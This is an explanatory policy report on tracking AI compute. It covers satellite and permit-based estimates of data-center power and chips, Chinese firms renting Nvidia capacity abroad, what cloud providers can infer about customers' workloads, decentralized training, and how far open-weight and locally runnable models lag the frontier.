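The researchers first look for a site in company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then search satellite images for its exact location. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites arrive every few days and are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 cm or better show individual fans. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data center has large cooling units on or around the building, a row of backup generators and a substation nearby. Epoch AI found some unlisted Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus.

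Next they identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into the heat each unit can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the equipment's water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the usual engineering conversion.

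They then turn cooling into power:

IT power = (number of cooling units × capacity of each) ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies as well as computers. To get facility power, the researchers multiply IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon that run very efficient buildings, and by 1.4 for most others.

Permits provide a check on estimates of a data center's power. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the number and size of the generators, the address and sometimes blueprints. Backup capacity used to match a site's peak demand fairly well, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly well below the peak. For Abilene, the researchers had six separate sources that put one building's facility power between 139 and 190 MW, and they settled on 147 MW.

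The last conversion is from power to computing:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for the rest of the server and network)

The owner usually doesn't disclose which chips it installed, so the researchers assume it used whatever it was buying about three months before the building opened. Abilene is easier to estimate because its builder, Crusoe, disclosed the number of chips. Each building there has 103 MW for 50,000 chips, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the other equipment. Each chip has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, so a building has about 127,000 H100-equivalents and the campus has eight times as many.

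The cooling model can in principle be wrong by a factor of two, because the same cooling unit removes more or less heat depending on how hard it runs. In the two cases where the researchers knew the true capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where they had some other figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. These results slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers tuned it with the same reference data. They expect 80% of IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

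Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for one building, which was clearly too much for its size. Guessing the wrong chip also adds error, particularly for sites that will not open for two or three years. Epoch AI's projection for Shackelford fell from 4.2 million H100-equivalents in April 2026 to 3.6 million in July, although the planned power did not change.

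Dates are uncertain too. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, provided it has power and cooling by then. For sites that have held the size record, it expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true computing power and within three months of the actual opening date. For other sites, the margins are a factor of 1.5 and six months.

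### Horinger

This method is harder to apply to a Chinese site, because outsiders have fewer permits and company statements to work from. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies it to a campus that Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, has built in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because it has so few cooling towers that its buildings are unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones had enough cooling for a total of 286 MW of IT power.

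The researchers then looked for signs of use. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, some of the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a blade moves between the satellite's recordings of different colours. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running by August 2026. The researchers inferred from Huawei's estimated chip sales that these held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to around three quarters of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B.

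Horinger's estimated capacity is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity using the August figure, as Cottier and Bye did, or about 5.5% using the latest one. They searched the main Chinese data center regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so the gap probably holds for China's largest sites in general. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, when several American sites should have millions.

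### Sites that the method finds late or misses

According to Epoch AI, the first AI building at Horinger was running by June 2025. A year later, the data behind Epoch AI's chart of the largest data centers still omitted Horinger and included only one Chinese site, Alibaba's at Zhangbei. Images of Horinger had existed all along, but Epoch AI had started with the United States and had not yet studied the site. It launched its data center database in November 2025 with 13 sites, all American, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing power (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). The database's coverage has since roughly tripled, mostly because of more searching.

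Some buildings are hard to measure even after someone finds them. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans on the outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become rarer as chips are packed more tightly and produce more heat. Sites under 100 MW are also easy to miss because they attract less news, and together they could hold a great deal of computing power.

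Analysts can also count a building too early, because satellite images show more reliably whether it is complete than whether its chips are running. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four buildings at Abilene were running. Five days later, Oracle said the site had 200 MW in operation, the capacity of only two buildings, and Epoch AI has since moved its start date for the other two to late May. Those two had looked finished from outside in March, although fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two.

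### Who can reach 10²⁶ FLOP?

How long a cluster takes to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked 2023 order, depends on its size and on how much useful work each chip does:

time = 10²⁶ ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × useful FLOP per second of each)

A reasonable estimate is that an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about a fifth of its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The rest is lost because chips wait for data or for each other, and because part of the work needs more precise arithmetic. In April 2026 Epoch AI projected 4.2 million H100-equivalents for the 2 GW site at Shackelford. Together they would do 1.68 × 10²¹ useful operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 17 hours, or 19 hours with the lower July projection. A thousand H100s would need about eight years.

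| H100-equivalents | Example | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 4,200,000 | Shackelford, as projected in April 2026 | 17 hours |
| 1,475,000 | Colossus 2 now | 2 days |
| 81,000 | Horinger now | 5 weeks |
| 50,000 | Smallest cluster that the 2023 order made owners report | 8 weeks |
| 29,000 | A site with about 23 MW of IT power | 100 days |
| 1,000 | A small commercial cluster | 8 years |

These times apply only if every chip in the cluster works on one training run. Large sites usually divide their chips among many jobs, so a real run at Shackelford would probably take longer than a day.

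The threshold still excludes universities, small companies and anyone else with a thousand chips or fewer. Training runs rarely last years, because better chips and methods would overtake them before they finished. The margin is smaller at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which a thousand H100s would reach in less than ten months.

But a developer no longer needs a giant site to reach the 2023 order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Reaching it in 100 days of training takes about 29,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 1/700 of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. At Abilene's ratio of power to computing, that much computing would draw about 23 MW. It would cost about $900 million to build at Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, or less to rent for a few months. Epoch AI normally starts tracking American data centers at about 100 MW, so a site this small would be harder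 to see than the giant ones.

### Does concentration make AI computing visible?

The largest AI data centers are mostly visible to outsiders. A campus like Shackelford covers nearly five square kilometres, takes years to build and needs chillers too large to hide. In the United States, local authorities also publish air, water and construction permits, which opponents of a project have good reason to read. A national government can demand more information than researchers can buy from a satellite company, so what outsiders have found is closer to the minimum a government could know than to the maximum.

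**On-site gas.** Many developers now generate their own electricity to avoid the long wait for a grid connection. This removes one source of evidence about their sites, the forecasts of large new demand that grid operators publish. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier*, the Shackelford campus is off the grid and has no public plan to join it. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* describes SpaceXAI's sites as running mainly on their own gas and batteries.

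Gas plants leave evidence, however, because their exhaust requires a permit. On November 19, 2026, Texas allowed the power company VoltaGrid to install 620 gas engines at Shackelford, with a capacity of 2,582 MW, which indicates the site's scale better than most grid filings would. Thomas reports that VoltaGrid's first permit had allowed only 210 engines with 709 MW, too little for even half the campus, so anyone relying on it would have badly underestimated the project. Records can also be split between states. Epoch AI notes that SpaceXAI put the gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the border in Mississippi, possibly to get them approved faster. Researchers can still find gas-powered sites in the United States, but they have to look in different records. Gas could hide more in a country that doesn't publish its permits.

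Splitting a project among several campuses does little to hide it when each one needs a gigawatt. Epoch AI has followed all seven American Stargate campuses from the first land clearing. Concealment is more plausible with many sites below 100 MW, because each is harder to find. It would then be hard to tell which sites belong together, because overhead photographs don't show whether two campuses share a network. According to Epoch AI, as of June 2026 developers seldom linked campuses into a single training cluster and had shown that this could work only below frontier scale. If the practice spreads, it will matter whether a rule counts linked sites together. The 2023 order counted only the machines in one data center, so an owner could have stayed below its threshold by dividing a cluster among sites. The November 2026 export rule counts linked sites together.

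**Commercial secrecy.** Companies have more reason to publicise the size of their sites than to say whose chips are inside. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the site that the developer QTS is building at Cedar Rapids to become the world's largest AI data center in November 2027, with 3.5 million H100-equivalents. But Epoch's data did not list who would own or use the chips.

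## Does a visible data center reveal its customers and their work?

The unnamed tenant at Cedar Rapids is unusual. At most of the largest sites, the main user is known because the developer or the owner has announced the deal. OpenAI uses Abilene, Anthropic uses Amazon's chips at New Carlisle, and Meta built Prometheus for its own models. Epoch AI could name the users even at Colossus 2, which serves at least three companies. If the government made Oracle verify its customer at Abilene, it would learn only what is already public. The 2024 proposal would not have required that check anyway, because OpenAI is American.

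Customer checks add more information at mid-sized cloud companies, which buy thousands or tens of thousands of chips and rent them out. Their customers are less well known, and some are subsidiaries whose names don't resemble the parent's or resellers with customers of their own. The best-documented examples are Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips in other countries because American export rules keep them from buying the same chips at home. Such rentals were generally lawful until the rule of November 2026, so a rental contract from before then is not evidence of wrongdoing.

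### Chinese companies renting abroad

In 2025 a single customer, Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, brought in 73% of the revenue of Nscale, a British cloud company. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) identifies Spring as a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Nscale's filing for an American share sale did not mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026), citing the Financial Times, puts ByteDance's rental at 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway. A satellite photograph could have shown the Norwegian building, and a customer list would have named Spring, but identifying ByteDance required looking up who owned Spring.

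The Financial Times has since reported that Nscale has about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese firms, including one that will let Tencent use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) notes that the deals are at different stages. The $3 billion is therefore the value of agreements, and some of the computing may never be delivered. Demand was rising before the new rule. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cites three unnamed people who said Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington tightened the restrictions.

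Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company spun off from the Chinese gaming company 7Road, is a larger and less clear case. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that studies illicit networks, cites reports by Bloomberg and the New York Times that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports up to 2025. Thairath Online, also citing Bloomberg, adds that the purchases were worth many thousands of times Megaspeed's cash on hand and that the company did not explain where the money came from.

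Reuters has since reviewed internal Megaspeed records that may be part of the explanation. The records list 110 contracts, loans and other entries from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). That total overstates the business because it includes deposits and counts some overlapping transactions more than once. A frequent customer is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company owned by Alibaba. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion for systems that Apex would use until 2028. Another entry, worth $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second), due by the end of February 2026.

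Some of Megaspeed's purchases match these orders closely. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 2,248 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips, and Apex had an agreement for 2,248 "computing modules". Speedmatrix also ordered 249 GB300 modules for $804 million. If each is a standard Nvidia rack of 72 chips, rated at 180 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, the order totals exactly 44,820 petaflops. So Megaspeed probably bought this hardware with Alibaba in mind. But Reuters could not establish which transactions went through, who ultimately used the equipment or whether anyone obtained the American licences some deals may have needed.

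The table compares the rentals for which a chip count or capacity is available. Each Nvidia Blackwell chip, including the B200 and GB300, counts as roughly 2.5 H100s.

| User | Where | Hardware | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Norway, from Nscale | 2,304 B200 | 5,800 | Financial Times, relayed by Dina |
| Tencent | Indonesia, from Nscale | 6,000 GB300 | 15,000 | Unnamed sources; planned |
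| Alibaba | From Megaspeed; site not given | 44,820 petaflops | 45,000 | Internal records; delivery unconfirmed |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell | 5,800 | Tan's account |

All four are well above the November rule's threshold of about 760 H100s, and the Alibaba order is about 60 times that threshold. But even that order is less than a twentieth of what Abilene holds, so a government that watched only the giant sites would miss all four.

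### What investigators have established about Megaspeed

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export control violations. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official chronology. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, American agents and Singaporean police also inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. The statement announces no charges against Megaspeed and no finding that it broke the law.

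On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Speedmatrix and Apex, to the Entity List, its export blacklist, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department did not claim in the rule that a diversion took place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026) and has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

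Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and they are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people (The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026)). Malaysia is investigating Speedmatrix over possible diversion.

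The central allegation is that chips bought for Southeast Asia ended up in China. According to Epoch AI's summary, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. This gap does not prove the allegation, because the chips could have gone to the company's projects in Indonesia and Thailand. *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Free Malaysia Today, reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. That link alone does not establish that the chips came through Megaspeed.

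News coverage often confuses the suspicion that Chinese companies used Megaspeed's chips over the internet with the suspicion that the chips themselves went to China. Officials have to identify the customers to investigate remote use, and go into the building and count chips to investigate smuggling. Satellite photographs are little help with either, because they don't show who uses the chips or how many are inside.

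Customer checks are harder when more parties are involved. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne, the landlord at one Malaysian site, cut ties with Speedmatrix after the blacklisting. Speedmatrix bought servers and had about $300 million in cloud-service agreements with its Singaporean parent. The parent dealt with Apex, which belongs to Alibaba, and Alibaba runs its own cloud business. Each company in such a chain knows the next one, but a regulator who wants to identify the final user may have to question all of them.

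Delay is also a problem. Speedmatrix's order for 249 GB300 modules is dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and American agents visited Megaspeed's office. The seller was Aivres, a Californian company with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Whether or not Aivres delivered the order, the American government did not blacklist Megaspeed for another 16 months.

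### What a provider can tell about the work

How much a provider knows depends on what it sells. A landlord that leases space and power sees little more than electricity use and the network cables leaving the building. A cloud company that rents out its own servers also knows which chips each customer has, for how long, and how the network connects them. A company that runs the software for a customer knows even more.

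Billing records give an upper limit on the size of a training run:

maximum FLOP = number of chips × seconds rented × peak FLOP per second of each

If a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days, the chips can do at most 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so the provider can rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on that rental without looking at the customer's activity. With 20,000 chips, the limit rises to 3.1 × 10²⁶, but at a more realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, the total would be only 6.2 × 10²⁵. The provider would then need to know how heavily the chips were used and whether they were all used for the same computation.

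Network traffic helps reveal what kind of work a customer is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results every few seconds, in a regular pattern that lasts for weeks, and little of the traffic leaves the cluster. In a chatbot service, small groups of chips each run a separate copy of the model and exchange little data with other groups. Requests and answers flow in and out of the building all day and fall off when users are asleep. A provider can measure the volume and timing of this traffic without reading it.

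Heim, Fist and colleagues argue from differences of this kind that providers could probably tell large training jobs from inference. This is plausible for the extremes, but it is an engineering judgement and cannot replace an error rate measured on real customers' jobs. Ordinary work often falls between these extremes. A company that runs a model overnight over millions of documents is doing inference, but its computing use does not rise and fall with users' daily activity. A weather simulation exchanges data between chips constantly, as training does. Fine-tuning is training, but may occupy only a few servers for an afternoon.

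Some of the information the 2024 proposal asked for is not in a provider's records. Allison and Triolo note that the reports would have covered the model and the customer's cybersecurity, including past breaches that might expose the model's weights. Cloud companies would have had to ask their customers for this information and, in most cases, believe the answers. Allison and Triolo also doubted whether it would be enough for officials to judge which customers were dangerous.

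### Privacy, cost and sovereignty

A provider could learn more by inspecting the customer's code and data. But the data may include medical records or other people's messages, and the code may be the most valuable thing an AI company owns. The cloud company reading it may also be a competitor, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google all develop their own models.

Foreign governments also object that the information would go to Washington. Allison and Triolo compare the proposal with the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that made it easier for American courts to obtain data held on servers abroad and caused a backlash in France. A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that American reporting rules threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". The proposal would also have let the US government order a provider to cut off a foreign customer, without making clear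 to allies how officials would decide.

Checking customers also costs money. Industry pushback had already stalled an attempt to write customer-check rules early in the Biden administration. The cost would probably be hardest on mid-sized cloud providers, which have fewer lawyers than Amazon and more of the customers whose ownership is worth checking.

Supporters reply that the rules can be narrow. Allison and Triolo wrote that American officials could argue that the reports on AI training would at first affect only a handful of foreign companies able to train the most advanced models. Most of the important developers in allied democracies had already agreed to share information about training voluntarily. This is a better defense of the training reports than of the identity checks, which would have applied to every foreign account.

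The other reply is to change who receives the information. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would then exchange selected details under agreed rules. A cloud company would only confirm that its customer had filed a report, and would not routinely send Washington anything sensitive. This would ease the concerns about sovereignty and trade secrets. It would work poorly for customers in countries outside the agreement, and they expect that bringing China into it would be a significant challenge.

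These objections are all weaker when applied to traffic volumes and chip counts, which a provider can collect without opening a customer's files. Most of the dispute is about the remaining questions, such as what a model can do and whether anyone has tested it.

### What a known developer does with its chips

Knowing that OpenAI is the customer at Abilene answers few questions about the work there. A developer uses its chips for small experiments, large training runs, tests, and serving the public, all at the same time. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. The final training runs of the models it released took only a minority of that $5 billion. Oracle's monthly bill for Abilene would show the total but not a reliable breakdown by use.

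A developer may also have more capable models than the ones it has released. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for many months. Outsiders knew about the model only because OpenAI chose to tell them. A developer can use such a model internally, for instance to write code or design experiments, and this use would not appear in any customer record.

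The kind of work the chips do has also been changing. Until about 2024, most of the compute in a model's training went into pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers now also use large amounts of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. When xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, introduced Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as it had for the previous model, which made this stage about as large as pre-training.

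Reinforcement learning makes training harder to recognise and to count. Much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, which is inference, so a provider may see chips working in small groups, much as they would for a chatbot. If a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses the same amount for reinforcement learning, the model crosses a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP only if the rule adds the two stages together. If one company does the pre-training and another continues from the published weights, both may fall below the threshold.

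A more basic limitation of the 2024 proposal was that only training triggered its reports on AI. A model can often do better on a hard problem when it runs for longer, and many copies can work on different parts of a large project. If a foreign developer reported a training run in January and then spent the rest of the year using the finished model on 100,000 rented chips to look for software vulnerabilities, the provider would have reported the training but not the search, even though the search is closer to the harm named in the proposal.

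Officials could count every stage of training, or also require reports on large inference jobs. The November 2026 rule covers inference, but officials learn very little about the work from it. Only a few companies do frontier training, whereas a threshold for reporting inference would cover banks, search engines and other large businesses that run models all day.

### Training over the internet

Everything so far assumes that the cluster is in one building. A few projects have instead trained models on chips in many places, joined by ordinary internet connections. These connections are far slower than the networks inside a data center, so each group of chips trains on its own for a while before sharing its changes to the model with the others.

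The size of a pre-training run can be estimated from two published numbers:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

The company Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1 across three continents in late 2024, using at most 112 H100s at a time. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, a larger model finished in early 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, for roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

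Covenant-72B would have needed about 200 times as much compute to reach the 2023 order's general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The gap with the frontier is wider. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which is now well over a year old, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B.

The gap has been narrowing, however. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute in the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20 times a year since 2020, compared with about 5 times a year for frontier runs. If both rates held, decentralized runs would close a thousandfold gap in about five years. Epoch AI thought this unlikely because the projects would need vastly more hardware than they have attracted so far. Early growth is also easier when a project starts with a few dozen chips.

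Linking a company's own large campuses is a separate development that involves much faster connections and far more chips. The nearer concern with training runs over the public internet is that they can exceed the lower reporting thresholds. Covenant-72B is a general language model, but its training took nearly five times the 10²³ FLOP at which the 2023 order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological data.

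## How soon do frontier capabilities run on cheap hardware?

Few people who want a capable model need to train one, because they can use an open-weight model from a company such as Moonshot or DeepSeek in China. Rules about large clusters don't apply to most of these users, so it matters how long frontier capabilities take to reach them. Researchers call this delay a capability lag, which is the time between the first model to reach a given level and the first model of another kind, such as an open-weight one, to match it.

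### How researchers measure the lag

Most studies take an open-weight model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, and look for the first closed model that scored at least as high. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the lag as a subtraction:

lag = D − T

D is the date the open-weight model came out, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached its score.

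Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on April 20, 2026, and scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released on November 13, 2025, had scored 149.7. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed K2.6's score on November 18, 2025, with about 153.5, so K2.6 was 153 days, or five months, behind.

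The scores are less exact than the dates. Epoch AI's ranges for the two models overlap widely, at 148.4 to 159.3 for K2.6 and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released on December 11, scored only 0.3 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro. If K2.6 were treated as matching GPT-5.2, its lag would be 130 days.

Epoch AI's own averages use a generous rule. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark data, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. This rule produced the four-month average for January to May 2026. If the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, as in the K2.6 example, the average is six months.

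The result also depends on the day of measurement, because the lag grows until someone releases a better open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026, which was 64 days after Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

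### The main estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. The estimate rose to four months in 2026, but changing the measurement rule can add two months. In points, the gap rose from about 7 to 8, with a 90% range of 7 to 11 for the later figure. These numbers are weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind.

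Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with a low of four months and a high of 14. The high dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, yet their average lag is longer than the three months estimated for open-weight models in general. The estimates differ because the study of Chinese models counted two models as level only if their scores were within one point, a stricter rule, and left out American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, which were among the best available for part of the period.

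When Epoch AI did its study of Chinese models, none had passed OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025. In the scores published in May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is ahead of o3. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on January 27, 2026, just over nine months after o3.

| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source and main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI; an average over nearly three years |
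| Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI; 6 months by a stricter rule |
| Best open-weight model | December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka; one model on one day |
| Best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo | December 3, 2026 | 177 days | Raschka; one model on one day |
| Chinese and American models | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months | Epoch AI; ranged from 4 to 14 months |

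Raschka's figures use the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. The firm's *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate based on item response theory, a method from school testing that works out the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. This makes it possible to compare models that were given different tests.

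Forecasts that the lag will soon disappear have done poorly. In June, Dborin (2026, *Prediction*) fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on another Artificial Analysis index, and the line reached zero on December 3, 2026. Raschka measured the lag that day and found it was three months. Dborin didn't believe the forecast himself. When he repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, the average lag was flat at just under five months.

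Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) get a more dramatic result in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* with a different measure. They divide the history of language models into three eras and time how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model of each. DeepSeek's R1 took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model. K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the AI agent era. They conclude that the time halves with each era. Three eras are not much evidence for a trend, and the result depends on which model opens an era. With GPT-5.2 in place of Opus 4.5, the last figure would be six months. Closed models also keep improving while open-weight models catch up with the first one, so a shorter catch-up time does not mean that the distance to the current frontier has halved.

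The lag also varies with the kind of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test in which open-weight models were about seven months behind at judging photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in hacking.

### Downloading a model is easier than running it

All these figures give the date on which people could download a model. Most people who download the best ones could not run them on anything they own. The obstacle is memory, since a chip works at a useful speed only if the weights are in memory close to it:

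weights in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights with 8 or 16 bits per parameter. Users can round each weight to 4 bits, called quantization, which makes the model much smaller and usually only slightly worse. At 4 bits, the weights of a model with 32 billion parameters take up 16 GB, and those of a model with a trillion take up 500 GB. The smaller model fits on one gaming card with 32 GB of memory, while the larger would need 16 such cards for its weights alone.

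A rented server can hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of chip memory, and Amazon Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, would take 550 GB. Anyone with a cloud account and a credit card can rent such a server by the hour. The export rule of November 2026 starts at about 758 H100s, so even a Chinese company could rent more than 90 of these servers before the rule applied.

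Many users of open-weight models send requests to a hosting company instead of renting a server. The company runs the model and charges by the amount of text. One such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues, twice as many as OpenAI handled for its developer customers in late March. Even though the model is free to download, the hosting company still has records of these customers.

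**At home.** A model needs memory for more than its weights:

memory needed = weights + cache + overhead

The cache holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so it grows with the length of the task. Epoch AI assumes about 7 GB of cache for 8,000 tokens of text and 2 GB of overhead for a typical model. Quantized files average slightly more than 4 bits per parameter. On these assumptions, a 32 GB card can fit a model with up to about 40 billion parameters.

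Longer tasks lower that limit. At 20,000 tokens, about what some reasoning models write in a single answer, the cache grows to about 16 GB, leaving 14 GB for the weights, or about 25 billion parameters. Epoch AI notes that the cache can be shrunk, so the limit is not firm. Having enough memory also doesn't guarantee good speed. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* found severe software bottlenecks on a card with enough memory for the model.

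*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) describes how a programmer fit DeepSeek V4 Flash onto a laptop with 128 GB of memory. The model has 284 billion parameters, which would take 142 GB at 4 bits each. The programmer stored most of the parameters at about 2 bits and the most sensitive ones at 8, which reduced the file to 81 GB.

Such a large model would normally be too slow on a laptop. The chip has to read every weight in use to produce each token, and reading 40 GB each time limits even an expensive laptop to about ten tokens a second. DeepSeek V4 Flash avoids this limit because it is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many parts that uses only a few of them for each token. The laptop has to hold all 284 billion parameters but reads only 13 billion of them per token.

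### How far behind is a home machine?

The best-known estimate is now 16 months old. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost less than $2,500, were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It fitted one trend line to the best small open-weight models and another to the best models of any kind, then measured the average gap between them.

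The lag depended on the test. It was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a little over seven months on two sets of hard exam questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. The longer lag on LM Arena suggests that developers had tuned the small models to standard tests.

On GPQA-Diamond, one of the exam benchmarks, LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier, when it was the best model available.

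Epoch AI has not published a newer estimate for gaming cards, but other published scores allow a rough one for April 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, released on April 22, takes 15 GB at 4 bits and scored 46 on the Intelligence Index. Gemini 3 Pro scored 48 on the same version of the index, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. It came out 155 days before Qwen3.6 27B, so the lag was at least five months, and longer if an earlier closed model had also reached 46. The Qwen score slightly overstates what a home user would get, because Artificial Analysis tests the full-precision model, and a 4-bit copy typically scores one to three points lower.

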